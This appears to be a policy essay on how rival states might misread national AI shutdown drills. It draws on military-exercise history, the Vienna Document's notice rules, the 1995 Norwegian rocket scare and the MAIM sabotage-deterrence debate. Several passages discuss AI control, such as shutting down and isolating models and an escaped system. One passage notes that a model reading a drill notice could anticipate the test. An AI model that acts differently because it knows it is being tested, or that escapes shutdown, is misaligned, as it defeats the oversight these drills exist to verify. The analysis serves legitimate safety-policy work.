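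Now suppose the neighbouring country mobilises whenever the probability of an attack passes 5%. With occasional exercises, it would mobilise for about five false alarms a year but be ready for the attack, whereas with frequent exercises it would have no false alarms but the attack would surprise it. Exercises cause less alarm as they become familiar, which also makes them better cover for an attack.

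The neighbour can do better by looking for signs that an exercise wouldn't produce. Shortly before the 1973 attack, for example, the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. If an evacuation like that precedes half of all attacks but happens in only 1% of quiet weeks, seeing one multiplies the odds of an attack by 50. With frequent exercises, that would still raise the odds from 1:50 to 1:1. These figures are invented and assume that the two signs are independent, but they show why one unusual sign can be stronger evidence than a large but familiar troop movement.

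### Russia's exercises before the 2022 invasion

Russia gathered troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, described the build-up as exercises and then withdrew some of the troops. A second build-up followed that autumn. In February 2022 Russia and Belarus began joint exercises that they said would end on 20 February. On 15 February Russia announced that some units were returning to base, but American officials said that more troops were still arriving. Egypt had similarly sent reservists home before attacking Israel in 1973. On 20 February Belarus announced that the exercises would continue, and Russia invaded Ukraine four days later.

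Russia's cover story worked less well than Egypt's had. The United States and Britain publicly predicted an invasion, partly because they had intelligence about Russia's plans. Other governments were more doubtful, but the exercises may not have been the main reason. France's chief of defence staff said afterwards that French intelligence had thought an invasion would be too damaging for Russia. An analyst who believed that could have dismissed the story about exercises and still thought Russia was bluffing.

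### The Vienna Document's rules on notice and observers

European governments already had an agreement meant to make exercises easier to tell from preparations for war. The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, commits the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, to share information about their forces and accept inspections. It is only politically binding, so a state that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

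A state must normally give 42 days' notice of a large exercise and invite observers to the largest ones. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* lists the thresholds, and reaching any one of them is enough:

| Forces taking part | Notify other states | Invite observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers of at least 100 mm | 250 | 250 |

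The threshold for observers falls to 3,500 troops for landings by sea, helicopter or parachute. Apart from such landings, the rules mainly cover ground forces. They would not apply to an AI shutdown drill, even one that involved military hackers.

Surprise exercises, in which commanders haven't warned the troops taking part, are exempt from advance notice. The state can wait until the exercise begins to notify others, and it need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. This lets an army check whether its troops can respond without preparation, but it also leaves neighbours without warning when they need it most. Russia began a large surprise exercise on 26 February 2014, as its forces were seizing Crimea.

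States can also stay just under the thresholds. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, 300 below the number that requires observers. Many Western estimates of the true number were several times higher.

Under the Vienna Document, a worried neighbour can ask for an explanation and then a meeting. Several states tried this during the build-ups of 2021. *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (Hernández, 2023) reports that Russia refused to answer Ukraine's request but accepted a Swiss inspection in two border regions. In early 2022, before the invasion, Russia stopped hosting inspections, citing COVID-19. The rules didn't prevent the war, but they gave Russia an easy way to reassure its neighbours, so its refusal was weak evidence that the exercises were not routine.

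The agreement is now badly weakened. Russia refused to share data on its forces for 2023, arguing that the information would reach Ukraine and the Czech Republic, which had cut back their own cooperation. By February 2023, 50 states had provided their data and four more had done so late. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had said in August 2022 that the document was formally in force but had no prospect of practical use. He argued that without trust, verification becomes a source of intelligence. The argument was convenient for a country at war, but giving away intelligence is a real drawback of letting a rival watch.

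States sometimes still open their exercises to observers voluntarily. Before the Zapad exercise of September 2025, Belarus halved the number of troops it had announced, from about 13,000, and moved its part of the exercise away from NATO's borders. Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025) reports that this removed Belarus's duty to invite Western observers, but that it invited every Vienna Document state anyway, including Ukraine. The Jamestown Foundation noted that the smaller exercise might not have required notice. The Arms Control Association's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* reports that an American military attaché attended and that, by the Kremlin's count, 16 countries sent observers.

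The argument over transparency continued despite the invitations. A European Commission spokesperson urged Russia and Belarus to comply fully with the Vienna Document, and a statement circulated at the OSCE (2025) called the EU's complaints absurd. President Putin said that 100,000 people had taken part in the two countries' exercise. An observer at a Belarusian training ground could therefore have seen nothing suspicious and still known little about the rest of the exercise.

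### A rocket notice that did not reach the radar crews

Advance notice can fail if it doesn't reach the people watching for an attack. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. They had notified dozens of countries, including Russia, but according to Smithsonian Magazine the notice never reached Russia's radar technicians, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, and his aides activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. Experts disagree about how close the episode came to causing one.

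Norway's foreign ministry had sent its letter to embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994. The letter named the rocket and gave the areas of sea where each stage might fall. But it allowed for a launch between 5 a.m. and noon on any day from 15 January to 10 February, a total of 189 hours for a flight of under half an hour. The ministry also told the embassies that no reply was necessary, so the Norwegians could not tell whether anyone had passed the letter on.

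The letter may have been lost, or Russian officials may have received it and expected another small rocket. Norway had already launched more than 600 rockets from the site, all much smaller than this one. If so, familiarity made the notice less useful, because nobody looked for what had changed.

Both problems have fairly simple remedies. The sender could state plainly how the event differs from previous ones, and phone again just before the launch. It could also ask the radar centre itself to acknowledge the notice, because a diplomat's receipt shows only that an embassy has the letter.

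### What a shutdown drill could look like from abroad

No government is known to have misread an AI shutdown drill, so any account of how one might is inference from cases like these. Foreign governments would almost certainly notice a large drill. Their citizens and companies might lose access to a model, while their intelligence services might see network traffic fall, data centres use less power or military cyber units go on alert. The table gives some plausible ways a rival could interpret these signs if it didn't know about the drill.

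| What outsiders could see | As a real accident | As preparation for attack | As concealment of a new capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A widely used model goes offline | The developer has lost control of it | The government wants its computing power for a military operation | The developer is moving its machines to a secret project |
| Data centres disconnect from outside networks | Staff are trying to contain an escaped system | Staff are protecting the machines from retaliation | Staff are keeping foreign spies away from a new model |
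| Military cyber units go on alert | They are hunting for copies of the system | They are about to launch a cyberattack | They are guarding the new model |
| Senior officials gather at short notice | They are deciding how to respond to the accident | They are approving the attack | They are discussing how to use the new model |

Each sign has a harmless explanation, and a company outage alone would probably cause little concern. But a national drill would produce several signs together, and a rival might mistake them for independent evidence when they all came from one exercise plan. Involving military cyber units would alarm a rival most, since companies have outages regularly but seldom in coordination with the armed forces. Leaving those units out would make the drill easier to interpret, but the drill would then not test whether they and the companies can work together.

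The rival's response could also be dangerous. A rival that believed an AI system had escaped might cut network connections to the country holding the drill or disconnect its own data centres, which would look to that country like a real emergency. Political tension would make this more likely. Perroots advised against raising the American alert in 1983 when he had little evidence of a threat, but an official who feared an AI attack within minutes might not wait for more evidence before acting.

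### When a rival might respond with sabotage

Much of the relevant research concerns sabotage between states, not drills. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They say rivals would have reason to act because the state might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control of a highly capable AI and threaten their survival.

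A rival that sees data centres being isolated during a shutdown drill might conclude that the state has lost control of its AI. If it sees a model being moved into a guarded building, it might instead conclude that the state is about to gain a decisive advantage. Either conclusion could give the rival a reason to attack. This is an inference from their argument, and a government seems unlikely to risk war over one ambiguous outage. A cyberattack to find out what was happening seems more likely.

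Hendrycks and colleagues recommend measures that would help, including clearly communicated escalation ladders and greater transparency into data centres. They acknowledge that defining thresholds and signalling intent are difficult and have no purely technical solution. For example, a state could agree with its rivals that an announced disconnection of a few hours doesn't count as a loss of control. It would be much harder to agree on what to do if the data centre stayed disconnected for a week.

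Critics question how stable such a system would be. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, which is harder than its supporters assume. If he is right, a rival would have little other evidence for interpreting a drill. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over a race, but warns that if better security made cyberattacks and covert sabotage impractical, states could threaten only missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. By the same reasoning, a rival that misread a drill would then have fewer ways to respond without starting a war.

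*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a similar system, in which sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It notes that the threat of sabotage alone might lead countries to avoid provocative AI development. They might also avoid provocative drills, and so never find out whether their shutdown plans work.

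A visible drill could also reassure a rival worried about another country's ability to control its AI, by showing that the country can stop a model quickly and keep it off. But the drill would reassure the rival only if it knew what had happened, and a failed shutdown would worry it more. Even a successful one might reveal which data centres matter most and how long they take to restart, which would be useful for planning sabotage.

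### Notices that would be hard to fake

An announcement is weak evidence of good intentions because an attacker can make one too, as Egypt did. Suppose a rival sees a shutdown and thinks a drill is ten times as likely as preparation for an attack. If the country always announces its drills and an attacker would announce a false one half the time, an announcement raises the odds of a drill from 10 to 1 to 20 to 1. If the country also always lets foreign observers stay until the machines restart, which an attacker would allow only one time in 20, the odds rise to 400 to 1.

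Letting foreign observers into a leading AI data centre may sound unrealistic. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, cites research suggesting that states with little trust in each other are unlikely to allow observers at cyber exercises, because they want to keep their capabilities secret. States on friendlier terms are more willing. He proposes demonstrations of AI-equipped military vehicles that would show how a state uses AI without revealing the software.

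Something similar might work for a data centre. Observers could read its electricity meter and check that its network connections were down, without seeing the model or the code. This would give them some assurance that the machines had stopped, although the country could be running the same model elsewhere. Miotto deals only with narrow AI in conventional weapons and equipment, so extending the idea to data centres is an inference.

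He also discusses accidents, such as a drone whose AI navigation fails, so that it crosses a border and the neighbouring country takes this for a hostile act. He recommends using named contacts or a crisis hotline to explain the failure quickly. A shutdown drill needs the same arrangement in case something goes wrong, for example if the country can't restart its data centres on time. The original notice would by then be misleading, and a rival might reasonably suspect that it had been false from the start.

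### Who could receive a warning in 2026

The United States and China, the two countries that most need to warn each other, did not sign the newest international promise to share AI alerts. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web. Google and Meta did not sign either. Members could probably use the same contacts to announce drills, but the alerts would be more useful in an agreed format that distinguished a drill from a real incident.

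American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended training AI on the outputs of American models, Reuters reported in November. These talks show that officials can discuss AI during a dispute, but a meeting arranged weeks ahead can't replace having an official who can be reached by phone at night.

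Their militaries also have a telephone link, and in 2014 they agreed on a voluntary way to notify each other of major military activities. But either side can decline a call, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to reach him in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis, and this episode suggests that they should also have considered whether anyone would answer.

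The U.S. and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in 1988 and are staffed around the clock, are a better model. The two countries use them to exchange notices of missile launches, and agreed in 2013 to use them for warnings about cyber incidents too. Miotto suggests the OSCE's communications network as another way to share information about military AI incidents. Neither arrangement would include China, which doesn't belong to the OSCE.

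Governments could test any of these channels cheaply. One country's duty officer would send the other country an exercise notice about an imaginary data centre shutdown and measure how long the notice took to reach the people who monitor AI and cyberattacks. Norway's 1995 letter would have failed such a test, whichever Russian office lost or misunderstood it.

### What advance notice costs

Announcing a drill in advance can reassure a rival, but it can also help an attacker. A criminal or foreign hacking team that knows when engineers will be practising a shutdown can attack while the engineers are busy. It can also disguise a real intrusion as part of the drill, or send a false order when staff are expecting orders.

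A vague date makes it harder to time an attack to coincide with the drill. If a country announces only that a four-hour drill will take place within two weeks, an attack at a random time in that period has about a 1% chance of coinciding with it. But a vague notice also reassures a rival less, which was one of the problems with Norway's letter. The country could publish the two-week period and then phone the rival's duty officers as the drill begins. The rival would then know the exact time, while most attackers would have no time to prepare. The rival might still want to attack, so the country should keep a separate security team out of the drill.

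Advance notice also makes a drill less realistic. Engineers who know the date can cancel their holidays, read the plan beforehand and check that their passwords work. The Vienna Document exempts surprise drills from advance notice, but a government could instead tell the rival the date and keep it from the engineers. For example, the United States could tell Chinese duty officers about a drill before the American engineers taking part, which would test the engineers without alarming Beijing. A leak would spoil the surprise.

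A model with access to the news or its developer's messages could also read the notice and expect a test. Organisers could keep a private notice off any system the model can read, but not a published one, so a private notice between governments is better for a drill meant to test the model's reaction. If the drill uses a harmless program in place of the model, a public notice affects the test much less.

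Most drills don't need international notice. Stopping one small group of a company's servers causes less disruption than many ordinary outages do, and foreign officials would learn to ignore notices if they received them constantly for such tests. Governments could agree on thresholds like those for announcing troop exercises, perhaps requiring notice when a drill disconnects a whole data centre, cuts off a model in other countries or involves military cyber units. They would need to count linked drills as one, or a country could avoid the rule by splitting a large exercise into several small ones.

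A government that always announces its large drills also gives up the option of passing off a real shutdown as an exercise. Officials might be tempted to do this to prevent panic if one of their models escaped. If they did, other countries would lose time they could have spent searching their own networks for copies of the model, and would have good reason to distrust the next notice.
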